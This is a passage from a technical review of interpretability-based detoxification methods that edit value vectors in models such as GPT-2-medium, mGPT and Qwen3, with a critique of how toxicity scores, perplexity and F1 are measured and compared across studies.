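Zeroing discards the whole vector, including any harmless words it promotes. Duan and colleagues remove only a part of each vector. They combine the most toxic of the directions they extracted from whole layers into a few, d₁, …, dₙ (4 in GPT-2-medium, 45 in Mistral-7B). The directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Every value vector in the chosen layers then becomes

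v′ = v − (d₁ · v) d₁ − … − (dₙ · v) dₙ

Each new value vector is perpendicular to all n directions. The layer's output is a sum of value vectors multiplied by their activations, so it is also perpendicular to these directions, whatever the activations are. Attention layers and any unedited MLP layers can still add output along these directions.

This projection removes a layer's push away from toxicity on some texts as well as its push toward toxicity on others. It changes every neuron in the layer, including nontoxic ones, but barely changes those whose value vectors are nearly perpendicular to the removed directions.

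### Subtracting from the residual stream

Lee and colleagues did not edit neurons to reduce toxicity. They changed the residual stream in the last layer on every token:

x′ = x − α W

A toxic vector can be suppressed by subtracting a scaled copy of it. The vectors tested were the weights of a toxicity probe, the value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19, and the first direction from a decomposition of the toxic value vectors. Subtracting neuron 770's vector in GPT-2-medium changed the five likeliest tokens after "You are such a piece of" from "sh\*t", "work", "trash", "garbage" and "a\*\*" to "work", "sh\*t", "s", "art" and "human". After "Holy", the top five changed from "sh\*t", "crap", "cow", "hell" and "f\*ck" to "Cow", "Grail", "cow", an exclamation mark and "Cross".

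The subtraction happens at the last layer, and almost nothing follows it except the scoring of tokens. Leaving layer normalization aside, the subtraction lowers each token's score by α times that token's fixed score under W. The amount is the same in every text, so it works much like a word filter with graded penalties. An offset also adds a constant vector, but in the neuron's own layer, so later layers can still amplify or cancel the change.

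### Silencing and subtraction on three inputs

Suppose a value vector has a fixed score of 0.5 for some toxic word, and its neuron has activations of 5, 0 and −0.1 on three inputs. Before any edit, the neuron adds 2.5, 0 and −0.05 to the word's score. The table shows how three edits change the word's score, ignoring layer normalization and any resulting changes in later layers.

| Activation | Silencing | Scaling to half | Subtraction with multiplier 2 |
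|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.1 | +0.05 | +0.025 | −1 |

Silencing the neuron changes the output only where the neuron fires, while subtraction changes it everywhere. On the first input, silencing divides by about 12 the word's odds relative to a token whose score is fixed at zero, and subtraction divides them by 2.7. On the second input, silencing does nothing, but subtraction again divides the odds by 2.7.

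The second input could be a text in which other neurons have made the toxic word likely. Subtraction would then reduce toxicity that this neuron did not cause. This weakens an argument by Lee and colleagues, who subtracted the vectors to validate their role in producing toxic text. Any vector with high fixed scores for swear words should lower toxicity when subtracted, even if no neuron ever writes it. For example, subtracting the probe's weights, which are not a value vector, lowered toxicity more than subtracting neuron 770's vector. The same objection applies to Li and colleagues, who take the drop in toxicity from negative offsets as confirmation that their 36 neurons contribute to toxic text. An offset adds a constant vector whatever the neuron does. Silencing is a fairer test of what a neuron contributes, although other neurons may partly compensate for the silenced one.

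The second input could also be harmless. The top tokens for neuron 770 include "garbage" and "trash", so subtracting its vector makes those words less likely in a text about recycling too.

On the third input, silencing the neuron makes the toxic word slightly more likely, because the neuron had been subtracting a little of its toxic vector. This effect is tiny for one neuron in GPT-2, at most 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.085 for this word's score, but most of the neurons closest to the probe in GPT-2-medium have a negative average activation. Silencing a hundred neurons like the one in the third row would raise the word's score by 5 and multiply its odds by about 150. Real neurons won't be this uniform, but the combined effect may help explain why toxicity in GPT-2-medium sometimes rebounded when Duan and colleagues suppressed more toxic vectors. They offer another explanation, that the remaining vectors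 can still combine to push the output in a toxic direction.

Silencing a toxic neuron only when its activation is positive would avoid the problem, as would choosing only neurons with positive average activations. Li and colleagues chose neurons the second way, but they didn't need to because they used a negative offset, which always pushes away from a toxic vector.

### What changes in a gated MLP

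Gated models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma compute the activation as m = f(g · x) × (u · x). The operations on v and x stay the same, and zeroing v is still equivalent to silencing the neuron. Zeroing u also silences the neuron, as does zeroing g, because f(0) = 0 in these models and there is no bias on the input side. Multiplying u by a factor scales the activation by that factor, but multiplying g does not, because f is nonlinear.

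An offset γ has to be added after f(g · x) is multiplied by u · x. Adding it to f(g · x) instead changes the activation by γ × (u · x), which can be positive or negative depending on the text, so a negative offset would strengthen the toxic vector on some inputs.

Gating also makes the third row of the table much more serious. A gated neuron can have an activation of −5.7, as in the earlier example, and silencing it would then raise the toxic word's score by 2.85 and multiply its odds by about 17. Anyone planning to silence a gated neuron should therefore first check the sign of its activation on toxic text.

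### Choosing the strength

Subtraction and offsets each need a multiplier, which researchers usually choose by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gave each actual next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

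Lee and colleagues scaled the vectors they subtracted until the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was close to the 23.34 of their DPO-trained model. The subtractions gave 23.30 to 23.56, compared with 21.7 for unedited GPT-2-medium. A caption in the paper's first version named the unedited model as the reference, but the published version corrects this. Matching perplexity makes the comparison with DPO fairer, since scaling the vectors up further could otherwise make subtraction look better.

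Geva and colleagues compared methods at different perplexities. Their fixed activation of 3 raised perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3, while a competing method, which lowers the probability of words the model favours when prompted to be toxic, reached 23.9. Part of their reported advantage in reducing toxicity may therefore come from a stronger edit.

Yang and colleagues subtracted the probe's weights from four models, choosing α to preserve perplexity and F1, which measures how many words the output shares with real Wikipedia continuations. They also tried a larger α in each model. The table converts their reported log perplexity back to perplexity.

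| Model | Unedited perplexity | Chosen α | Perplexity | Larger α | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 21.8 | 30 | 24.3 | 40 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 | 2 | 15.2 | 3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 3 | 250 | 5 | 282 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.8 | 5 | 9.3 | 7 | 13.9 |

Only the GPT-2-medium setting comes close to preserving perplexity. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the chosen α more than doubled it. The increase looks smaller in log perplexity, where 7.0 and 15.2 become 1.94 and 2.72. The perplexity of unedited Gemma-2-2B is so high that the test may not suit that model. The larger α lowered toxicity further in all four models, but only negligibly in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.260 to 0.251.

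α alone does not determine how strong the push is, because the strength also depends on the length of W, which α multiplies, and on the size of the residual stream. An α of 30 in GPT-2-medium is therefore not necessarily a push fifteen times as strong as an α of 2 in Llama-3.1-8B.

If α becomes very large, −αW outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and the model gives the highest scores to the tokens at the bottom of W's vocabulary projection, whatever the prompt. For neuron 770, those are fragments such as "anwhile" and "owship", which the model would probably repeat. More moderate values of α already cause damage through layer normalization, because the subtraction can increase the spread by which the model divides all scores, shrinking the differences between sensible words and nonsense.

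Silencing a neuron cannot remove more than the neuron adds, so a stronger effect requires silencing more neurons. The strength of Duan and colleagues' projection depends on the number of directions and on the layer where editing starts, since they edit every MLP layer from that one to the last. In Mistral-7B, starting at layer 3 raised perplexity from 7.49 to 9.7, while starting at layer 2 raised it to 231.7. In three of their four models, editing fewer layers left more toxicity but raised perplexity less.

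Matching perplexity does not guarantee that an edit is harmless. Wikipedia text contains few insults, so perplexity on it would hardly change if a model lost words like "disgrace" that a harsh book review needs. Perplexity also depends on how each team runs the test. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Duan and colleagues report 29.70 for unedited GPT-2-medium, while Lee and colleagues report 21.7. Perplexity is therefore useful for comparing edits within a study, but not across studies.

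### Run-time code and permanent edits

Duan and colleagues' projection overwrites the weights, so anyone who loads the edited model gets the less toxic version without extra software. Li and colleagues added their offsets while the model was running, using TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing a model's internal values. Such edits are lost if someone runs the same weights without the extra code, which matters for models that anyone can download.

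Many run-time edits could still be made permanent, as the last column of the first table shows. Scaling and silencing become changes to v, and constant additions become changes to a bias. For example, subtracting αW from the residual stream is the same as subtracting it from the bias of the MLP layer just before that point. GPT-2's MLP layers have this bias, but those of Llama and Mistral models would need one added. Lee and colleagues asked whether changing only the biases could reproduce the effect of DPO, and left the question open.

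Some edits need code at run time. One is silencing a neuron only when its activation is positive. A fixed value vector can't reproduce this in GPT-2. Another is replacing a neuron's activation with a different model's activation on the same text, which also requires running both models.

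## What do the toxicity scores measure?

The main studies of toxic value vectors test their edits in much the same way. Researchers give the model the beginning of a sentence, let it write another 10 or 20 tokens, and score the result from 0 to 1 with a classifier. If the scores fall after the edit, they conclude that the model has become less toxic. How well that conclusion holds depends on where the sentences come from and on what the classifier has learned to score as toxic.

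### The challenge prompts

The sentence beginnings, or prompts, come from the roughly 100,000 in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues used Perspective to score sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, so toxic sentences are much more common in the dataset than on the web. *RealToxicityPrompts* uses the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens long, as a prompt.

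Five models then continued every prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. They were GPT-1, the smallest GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL, a model that imitates a chosen kind of text. For 1,225 prompts, called the "challenge" prompts, each of the five models wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or higher. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves. Others look harmless but contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". Geva and colleagues used all 1,225, while Lee and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues used 1,199. It isn't clear why the other 26 are missing, but they are only 2% of the set.

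The selection rule uses the worst of 25 attempts, so a typical continuation can be much milder. If each of the five models reached 0.9 in only 5% of its attempts at some prompt, that prompt would still have a 20% chance of being selected. This helps explain why unedited models average around 0.5 on these prompts and not 0.9.

The challenge prompts are far from ordinary use. When the smallest GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, the chance that at least one of 25 texts would score 0.5 or more was 33%, or about 1.6% per text. On the challenge prompts, Geva and colleagues found that 58.5% of GPT-2-medium's continuations scored above 0.5. An edit that halves this figure has been tested only on prompts likely to elicit toxic text, and ordinary text has much less toxicity to remove.

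A model's toxicity score before editing seems to depend more on the prompts than on the model. Yang and colleagues report similar averages for four unedited models (0.545 for GPT-2-medium, 0.496 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.488 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.507 for Mistral-7B), although the last three did not exist when Gehman and colleagues chose the prompts. All four are pretrained models without the further training that makes chat assistants polite.

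### Perspective and Detoxify

Perspective comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. According to Gehman and colleagues, Jigsaw trained the 2020 version on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. The labels don't quite match the definition. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, that annotators could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, whether or not it would drive anyone away.

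Three of the *RealToxicityPrompts* researchers compared Perspective's scores with their own judgements. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2. The correlation between their judgements and the scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts. Both samples are small, but the tool was less reliable on machine-written text, which is what the studies of value vectors use it to score.

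Gehman and colleagues treat a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, so the scores are accurate probabilities only where about half the texts are toxic. In a collection where 2% of texts are toxic, a text with a score of 0.5 would therefore have only a 2% chance of being toxic. The assumption that half the texts are toxic is roughly right on the challenge prompts, at least by Perspective's own count.

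Yang et al. and Duan et al. instead used Detoxify, an open classifier that Hanu and the Unitary team released in 2020. It was made by fine-tuning BERT, a language model built to read text rather than write it, on comments from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran on the website Kaggle. Anyone can download Detoxify and rerun it on the same texts, which is impossible with Perspective because only Google has the model.

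### Why scores from different papers don't compare

| Study | Prompts | Classifier | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | 1,225 | Perspective | share of 20-token continuations above 0.5 |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,199 | Perspective | average score |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,199 | Detoxify | average score, greedy decoding |
| Duan and colleagues | 1,199 | Detoxify | score of the first 10 tokens |

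Unedited GPT-2-medium has a toxicity score of 0.453 in Lee and colleagues' test and 0.545 in Yang and colleagues', with the same number of prompts. Both studies also give it an F1 score of 0.193 on Wikipedia text, and Yang and colleagues' log perplexity of 3.08 is the logarithm of Lee and colleagues' 21.7. The difference in toxicity scores therefore likely comes from how toxicity was measured. It is larger than the drop of less than 0.08 that Duan and colleagues saw when they suppressed toxic vectors. Scoring one set of continuations with both classifiers would show how much of the difference comes from the classifier and how much from the way the texts were generated.

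The share of texts scoring above a threshold and the average score can also change by different amounts. Suppose an edit lowers every text's score from 0.55 to 0.45. The average falls by 18%, but the share above 0.5 falls from 100% to zero. If another edit lowers every score from 0.95 to 0.55, the average falls by 42% and the share stays at 100%.

With greedy decoding, the model always writes its most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one continuation. A small change in probabilities can therefore switch the output from one word to another. In the earlier example with "work", "trash" and "art", the two leading words tie when the toxic neuron's activation is 1. Greedy decoding always produces "trash" at an activation of 1.1 and never does at 0.9. If the model sampled words according to their probabilities, the share of "trash" would only fall from 49% to 44%. But if an edit lowered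 a swear word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the greedy output wouldn't change.

The score also depends on the length of the scored text. Ten tokens mostly show how the model completes the prompt. Twenty leave more room for a new insult, but also for harmless words that dilute the first one. It is hard to guess which effect is stronger.

Even two studies that both use Perspective may not be comparable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored all the prompts in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5 had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored 0.75 or more, only 5,228 still did. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th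 to 23rd place in the toxicity ranking, although its texts had not changed. Geva and colleagues published before this rescoring and Lee and colleagues after it. The challenge set also depends on the 2020 scores, so some of its prompts would probably not qualify today.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access after February 2026, so in October 2026 only existing users can still score texts. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check Lee and colleagues' 0.453 with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves a record of how the tool behaved, but that record won't include the new texts that GPT-2 writes after someone edits it in 2027.

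### What perplexity and F1 miss

A model that writes gibberish gets a very low toxicity score, so researchers also check that the edited model still handles ordinary language. The usual test is perplexity on WikiText-2. The model doesn't generate any text in this test, so the test can miss faults that appear only in generated text, such as repetition.

Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so it hardly changes when a model loses rare words such as "disgrace". Suppose an edit makes one token in every thousand a hundred times less probable and leaves the rest alone. The average negative log probability rises by ln(100)/1000, or 0.0046, which raises a perplexity of 21.7 to 21.8.

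F1 does test the model's own writing. Lee and colleagues gave the model 2,000 Wikipedia sentences as prompts and compared its continuations with the real ones. Precision P is the fraction of generated tokens that also occur in the real continuation, recall R is the fraction of real tokens that occur in the generated one, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the real text continues "the town was founded in 1850" and the model writes "the town was destroyed by a fire", the two share three words. Treating words as tokens, P is 3/7, R is 3/6, and F1 is 0.46. If the model writes "the town was founded in 1580", F1 is 0.83, although the date is wrong. Word order does not affect F1. Unedited GPT-2-medium scores only 0.193, and much of that presumably comes from common words such as "the" and "was", so F1 would barely change if the model lost knowledge or its tone changed.

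Perplexity and F1 can disagree. When Yang and colleagues replaced the activations of four large groups of neurons in GPT-2-medium, log perplexity stayed at 3.08, but F1 fell from 0.193 to 0.170. When they subtracted the probe in Gemma-2-2B, perplexity more than doubled, but F1 fell only from 0.231 to 0.228. A study that reports only one measure can therefore miss damage that the other would show. Both use Wikipedia, so neither tests conversation, fiction or dialect, where an edit against toxic words is more likely to do harm.

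### Labels shared by the probe and the classifier

The classifiers are not independent of the methods they evaluate. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained their toxicity probes on comments from a Jigsaw competition. Yang and colleagues' classifier, Detoxify, learned from data from the same series of competitions, so their probe and classifier probably saw many of the same comments. Perspective's training data are not public, but Jigsaw produced both Perspective and the competitions, and both draw on Wikipedia comments.

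Subtracting the probe's direction removes what Jigsaw's annotators tended to call toxic, and the classifier then measures the same thing. The fine-tuned models used for comparison also depend on these labels, because Lee and colleagues generated the toxic texts in the DPO training pairs by steering GPT-2 with the probe.

The reductions are still real. Lee and colleagues print continuations from before and after the subtraction, and the obscenities are gone from the later ones. Using the same classifier to select vectors and evaluate the results also doesn't guarantee a good result. The harmless vectors that Geva and colleagues chose with Perspective lowered Perspective's toxicity scores far less than the hand-picked ones did.

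The shared labels matter most where they are wrong. Suppose annotators often mislabeled a dialect as toxic. The probe's direction would partly point toward that dialect, and value vectors that promote its words would rank as toxic. Suppressing them would make the model worse at the dialect, but the classifier has the same bias, so its toxicity scores would fall and the change would look like an improvement. Perplexity on Wikipedia would not reveal the damage. Human raters who speak the dialect could notice it, but the studies in the table above all rely on automatic scores.

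### Dialect, quoted abuse and polite hatred

Hartmann and colleagues collect findings that Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and that it flags replies to hate speech, which often quote the abuse they answer. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective also systematically misses hate that relies on background knowledge and contains no offensive word. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human judgements of incivility at any threshold. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

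Detoxify has similar faults. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author" and may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

These errors suggest that both classifiers rely heavily on individual words, as Gehman and colleagues also caution about Perspective. This favours methods that target obscene tokens. Unedited GPT-2-medium continues the prompt "Holy" with "sh\*t, I'm so glad I got this book." The sentence is praise and wouldn't make anyone leave a discussion, but a classifier that responds to the swear word will probably score it as toxic. After Lee and colleagues subtract neuron 770's vector, the model writes "Cow!" instead, and the score presumably drops even though the original contained no insult. Suppressing a vector for contempt, such as that of neuron 771 of layer 12, might remove real contempt from a text but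 lower the score less, because the words are milder.

The prompts, which were selected using Perspective, add to this advantage because phrases such as "full of" and "piece of" are easy to finish with an obscenity. A neuron that promotes obscenities probably matters more on these prompts than it would on politely worded sexist or racist arguments.

The scores still measure more than the presence of banned words. When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from writing any word on a published list of slurs and swear words, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts at a toxic prompt fell only from 88% to 81%. In Geva and colleagues' test of a similar filter, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 46.9%. Some of the remaining toxic text may contain misspelt or unlisted obscenities, and some must be insults made of ordinary words. A method that only silenced the vectors for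 obscenities would leave much of this text untouched, and the average score would not show what kind of language it had removed. Perspective's separate scores for profanity, threats and attacks on identity, which Geva and colleagues report, are more informative about this.

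## How much toxicity does suppressing the vectors remove?

Since 2022, researchers have edited value vectors in small open models and reported cutting toxicity scores by anywhere from about a tenth to more than four fifths. The largest reductions came from edits that push the model away from toxic words on every token. Silencing toxic neurons, even 500 at once, removed only about a sixth of the score in GPT-2-medium, and probably less in a model from 2025.

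### Raising ten harmless vectors

Geva and colleagues published the earliest of these results in 2022. They set the activations of ten harmless value vectors in GPT-2-medium to 3 on every token and had the model continue the 1,225 challenge prompts. Perspective scored 58.5% of the unedited model's continuations above 0.5, and 30.8% of the edited model's. The edit nearly halved this share by changing the activations of only 0.01% of the model's value vectors.

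This edit shows that a few vectors can steer GPT-2-medium toward polite text, but it is not evidence of how much toxicity the toxic vectors cause, because it suppressed none of them.

The choice of vectors made a large difference. When Geva and colleagues raised the activations of ten vectors chosen for their low Perspective scores, 52.7% of the continuations still counted as toxic. These vectors serve as a rough control, because forcing any ten activations to a high value disturbs the model, which may itself remove some toxicity. The other 22 percentage points of the reduction seem to depend on words like "thanks" and "safe".

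The table gives the share of continuations that score above 0.5 in each of Perspective's categories. Self-debiasing, the competing method, lowers the probability of words the model favours when prompted to be toxic. The word filter stops the model from writing words on a banned list.

| Edit to GPT-2-medium | Toxicity | Severe toxicity | Sexually explicit | Threat | Profanity | Identity attack | Perplexity |
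|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 49.2% | 34.1% | 16.4% | 52.5% | 16.8% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors raised | 30.8% | 24.8% | 20.4% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 8.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten classifier-picked vectors raised | 52.7% | 44.0% | 33.2% | 13.3% | 47.6% | 15.3% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 26.4% | 21.7% | 7.8% | 32.0% | 8.4% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | 32.4% | 21.9% | 16.3% | 32.3% | 14.7% | not given |

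The word filter hardly changed the share of threats, since threats can be made without obscenities. Raising the hand-picked vectors cut threats by 63%, more than any other category, and nearly halved identity attacks. The vectors seem to change what a continuation is about, not just the word that completes the prompt. Constantly pushing the model toward "thanks" and "safe" over 20 tokens could well have this effect, though it would presumably also make the model worse at writing a tense scene in a thriller.

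Self-debiasing looks better when perplexity is considered. It removed 9.7 percentage points of toxicity per point of added perplexity, compared with 7.7 for the hand-picked vectors and 2.8 for the classifier-picked ones. These ratios are rough, because toxicity may not fall in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Geva and colleagues advise against using their method in real applications without further work, since it makes toxic text less likely but does not eliminate it.

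### Subtracting one vector from the last layer

In 2024, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of subtracting toxic vectors directly. Unedited GPT-2-medium had an average Perspective toxicity score of 0.453 on 1,199 challenge prompts. Subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19 lowered the score to 0.305, subtracting the first direction from their decomposition of 128 toxic value vectors lowered it to 0.268, and subtracting the probe's weights lowered it to 0.245. F1 stayed at 0.192 or 0.193, and all three subtractions raised perplexity by a similar amount, so the differences in toxicity are unlikely to come from one edit being much stronger than another.

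The differences in toxicity reduction probably come from how many kinds of toxic language each vector covers. The top tokens for neuron 770 are mostly obscenities, so subtracting its vector does little to reduce contempt or sexual remarks. The probe was trained on all kinds of toxic comments, with labels similar to Perspective's.

The DPO model had a toxicity score of 0.208 and a perplexity of 23.34. Subtracting one value vector therefore reduced toxicity 60% as much as DPO did, and subtracting the probe's weights reduced it 85% as much. At least by this measure, subtracting a single value vector is a surprisingly good substitute for training on thousands of text pairs.

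However, the swear words often remain near the top of the model's ranking. For the prompt "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the subtraction moved "sh\*t" from the most probable next token to the fourth. After "You are such a piece of", the word was still second. Greedy decoding would avoid it in both cases, but sampling would still sometimes produce it.

Lee and colleagues report no result for subtracting a random or harmless vector at the same perplexity, so part of the drop in toxicity could come from disturbing the model. The classifier-picked vectors in the 2022 experiment raised perplexity by 2.1, slightly more than these subtractions did, but removed only a tenth of the toxicity. That suggests most of the drop to 0.305 depends on the direction of neuron 770's vector.

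Lee and colleagues report that subtracting toxic vectors also lowers toxicity in Llama-2-7b. Subtraction can raise perplexity more in newer models, as in Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

### Offsets on 36 neurons in 17 languages

Li and colleagues (2024) reduced toxicity the most relative to the starting score, in the multilingual model mGPT. They first trained a toxicity probe on 15,294 toxic and 144,277 non-toxic English comments. The probe classified 94.3% of held-out comments correctly, compared with about 90.4% for labeling every comment non-toxic. Its area under the ROC curve, roughly the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, was 0.862 on a separate test set.

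Only 36 of the 100 neurons closest to the probe had a positive average activation while mGPT generated 20 tokens after English prompts. The prompts came from RTP-LX, a multilingual set of about 1,000. Some are professional translations from RealToxicityPrompts, and the rest are meant to elicit culture-specific toxic text.

Adding a negative offset to the 36 activations lowered the average Perspective score across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, a reduction of 82%. The 36 neurons are 0.02% of the model's total. This result is hard to compare with GPT-2-medium's because the prompts, languages and model all differ, and GPT-2-medium started from a much higher score of 0.453.

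The main text of the paper gives no perplexity for the model with these offsets, so the low toxicity score could partly reflect broken text. Li and colleagues measured fluency after preference training on English pairs, which lowered the average toxicity score of sampled continuations from 0.121 to 0.028, a relative reduction similar to that from the offsets. The perplexity of the continuations, measured with a separate multilingual model, rose from 18.7 to 23.7. The offsets could reduce fluency by less or more than this training did.

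The table shows some of the top tokens for four of the 36 value vectors. Many are fragments, as in the English-language models.

| Vector in mGPT | Some of the top tokens | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| layer 14, neuron 5723 | sex, porn, seks, sexo, lesbian, sexuelle, sessuale, XXX | sexual terms |
| layer 13, neuron 7176 | sex, femenino, girls, women, femmes, vrouwen, weibliche, kvinnor | women and girls |
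| layer 13, neuron 2337 | manipul, propaganda, corrupt, ignor, fraud, insult, Politiker | political accusations |
| layer 3, neuron 3137 | insult, criticism, accusations, Satan, antisemit, Obama, politician, gender | controversy |

The vectors group words by meaning across languages. The list for neuron 7176 includes words in about ten languages, among them Russian, Greek, Dutch and Swedish, but most of these words just refer to women and girls. A negative offset on this neuron makes them less likely in every text, including biographies and medical advice. The other lists contain words that are common in news reporting, such as "criticism", "politician" and "fraud". Some of the 82% may therefore come from the model avoiding certain subjects, which a toxicity classifier would score as an improvement.

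The researchers also wanted to know whether the key vectors are multilingual, meaning that the same neurons fire on toxic prompts in other languages. The evidence comes from the neurons' activations. The offset experiment cannot answer the question, because an offset acts whether or not the neuron fires. Li and colleagues found the 36 neurons with English prompts, but the neurons' average activation was also positive on prompts in many of the other languages. For this to happen, a toxic sentence in Spanish must produce a residual stream similar to that of its English counterpart.

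They tested that resemblance with 200 toxic prompts available in parallel translations. At each layer, they measured how often a sentence in another language could be matched to its English translation by the similarity of their representations, then averaged over the layers. Languages with higher matching accuracy also had a larger drop in toxicity after English-only preference training, with a correlation of 0.73. Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Swedish had the largest drops, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest. These four also had the least text in mGPT's training data, so the effect of scarce data is hard to separate from that of linguistic distance from English. In either case, the neurons seem to be shared across languages to different degrees.

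### Amplifying neurons and silencing them

In 2025, Duan and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with the GPT-2-medium neurons closest to a toxicity probe. Their test scores the first 10 tokens with Detoxify, and the unedited model scored 0.480.

Amplifying these neurons tenfold raised toxicity quickly, but suppressing them had little effect. Scaling their activations down, in some runs to zero, lowered the toxicity score by less than 0.08. Toxicity stayed high or even rebounded when more neurons were suppressed.

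Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, repeated the experiments and added Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small gated model from 2025. Amplifying the toxic neurons again raised toxicity sharply, and amplifying the least similar ones lowered it in Qwen3. They then suppressed the most toxic neurons by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 0.8. Silencing the 500 most toxic neurons lowered the score by only 0.08 in GPT-2-medium and 0.04 in Qwen3.

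If GPT-2-medium started from 0.480 again, its drop of 0.08 is a 17% reduction. The text gives no starting score for Qwen3-0.6B-Base, but three larger Qwen3 base models in the same paper start between 0.452 and 0.471. If Qwen3-0.6B-Base starts at a similar score, its drop of 0.04 is a reduction of about 9%.

Detoxify scores tend to be close to 0 or 1. In the 2026 paper, the 18 sample continuations from unedited models score between 0.855 and 0.997, and the samples from models with a much stronger edit score between 0.001 and 0.172. If silencing moved some continuations from near 1 to near 0 and left the rest unchanged, a drop of 0.08 in the average score would mean that it changed about 100 of the 1,199 continuations, and a drop of 0.04 would mean about 50.

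An instruction in the prompt can reduce toxicity as much as silencing 500 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B-Base. When Duan and colleagues told Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters not to write anything harmful or offensive, the models' toxicity scores fell by 0.058, 0.109 and 0.046, respectively. The comparison is loose because these models are larger, but silencing 500 neurons should arguably do better than one sentence of instructions.

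Largely the same team wrote both papers, so their results are not independent. The papers also cite a 2024 study by Mayne and three co-authors as reaching a similar conclusion. Two of those co-authors, Yang and Sondej, also co-wrote *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, so fewer teams support the result than the number of papers suggests.

Duan and colleagues infer that toxic vectors correlate with toxicity but are probably not its structural basis. The contrast between the effects of amplifying and silencing is weak evidence for this, because the two edits differ greatly in size. Multiplying an activation by ten adds nine times the neuron's usual contribution, while silencing removes it once. In the earlier example, where "trash" has a probability of 0.24, suppose that one toxic neuron supplies 0.3 of its score. Silencing the neuron lowers the probability to 0.19, while multiplying its activation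 by ten adds 2.7 to the score and raises the probability to 0.83.

In the 2026 experiments, Duan and colleagues amplified only the neurons' positive activations, which push toward toxic words. But silencing, as they describe it, applies to both positive and negative activations, so it also removes pushes away from toxic words.

Both papers also report tests that set the sign of every neuron's activation. When every neuron pushed toward the probe direction, GPT-2-medium's toxicity score was close to 1. With all the signs reversed, the score was close to 0 in both GPT-2-medium and Qwen3. Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that toxicity comes from the combined push of the whole layer. But the edit is very far from anything the model does on its own. GPT-2-medium has 4,096 neurons per layer. If their pushes along the probe direction were equal in size and random in sign, most would cancel,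 and the total would typically be about 64 times a single push. If they all had the same sign, the total would be 4,096 times a single push. A push this strong along almost any direction would determine what the model writes, and a score near 0 could mean that the output was no longer sensible text.

### The results side by side

| Study | Model | Edit | Scorer | Before | After | Reduction | Perplexity |
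|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-2-medium | raise 10 hand-picked harmless vectors | Perspective, share above 0.5 | 58.5% | 30.8% | 47% | 21.7 → 25.3 |
| Geva and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-2-medium | raise 10 classifier-picked harmless vectors | Perspective, share above 0.5 | 58.5% | 52.7% | 10% | 21.7 → 23.8 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2-medium | subtract neuron 770's value vector | Perspective, average | 0.453 | 0.305 | 33% | 21.7 → 23.30 |
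| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2-medium | subtract first direction of 128 toxic vectors | Perspective, average | 0.453 | 0.268 | 41% | 21.7 → 23.48 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2-medium | subtract the probe's weights | Perspective, average | 0.453 | 0.245 | 46% | 21.7 → 23.56 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | mGPT, 1.3B | negative offset on 36 active neurons | Perspective, average over 17 languages | 0.175 | 0.032 | 82% | not given in main text |
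| Duan and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-2-medium | scale down the neurons closest to the probe | Detoxify, first 10 tokens | 0.480 | above 0.40 | under 17% | not given |
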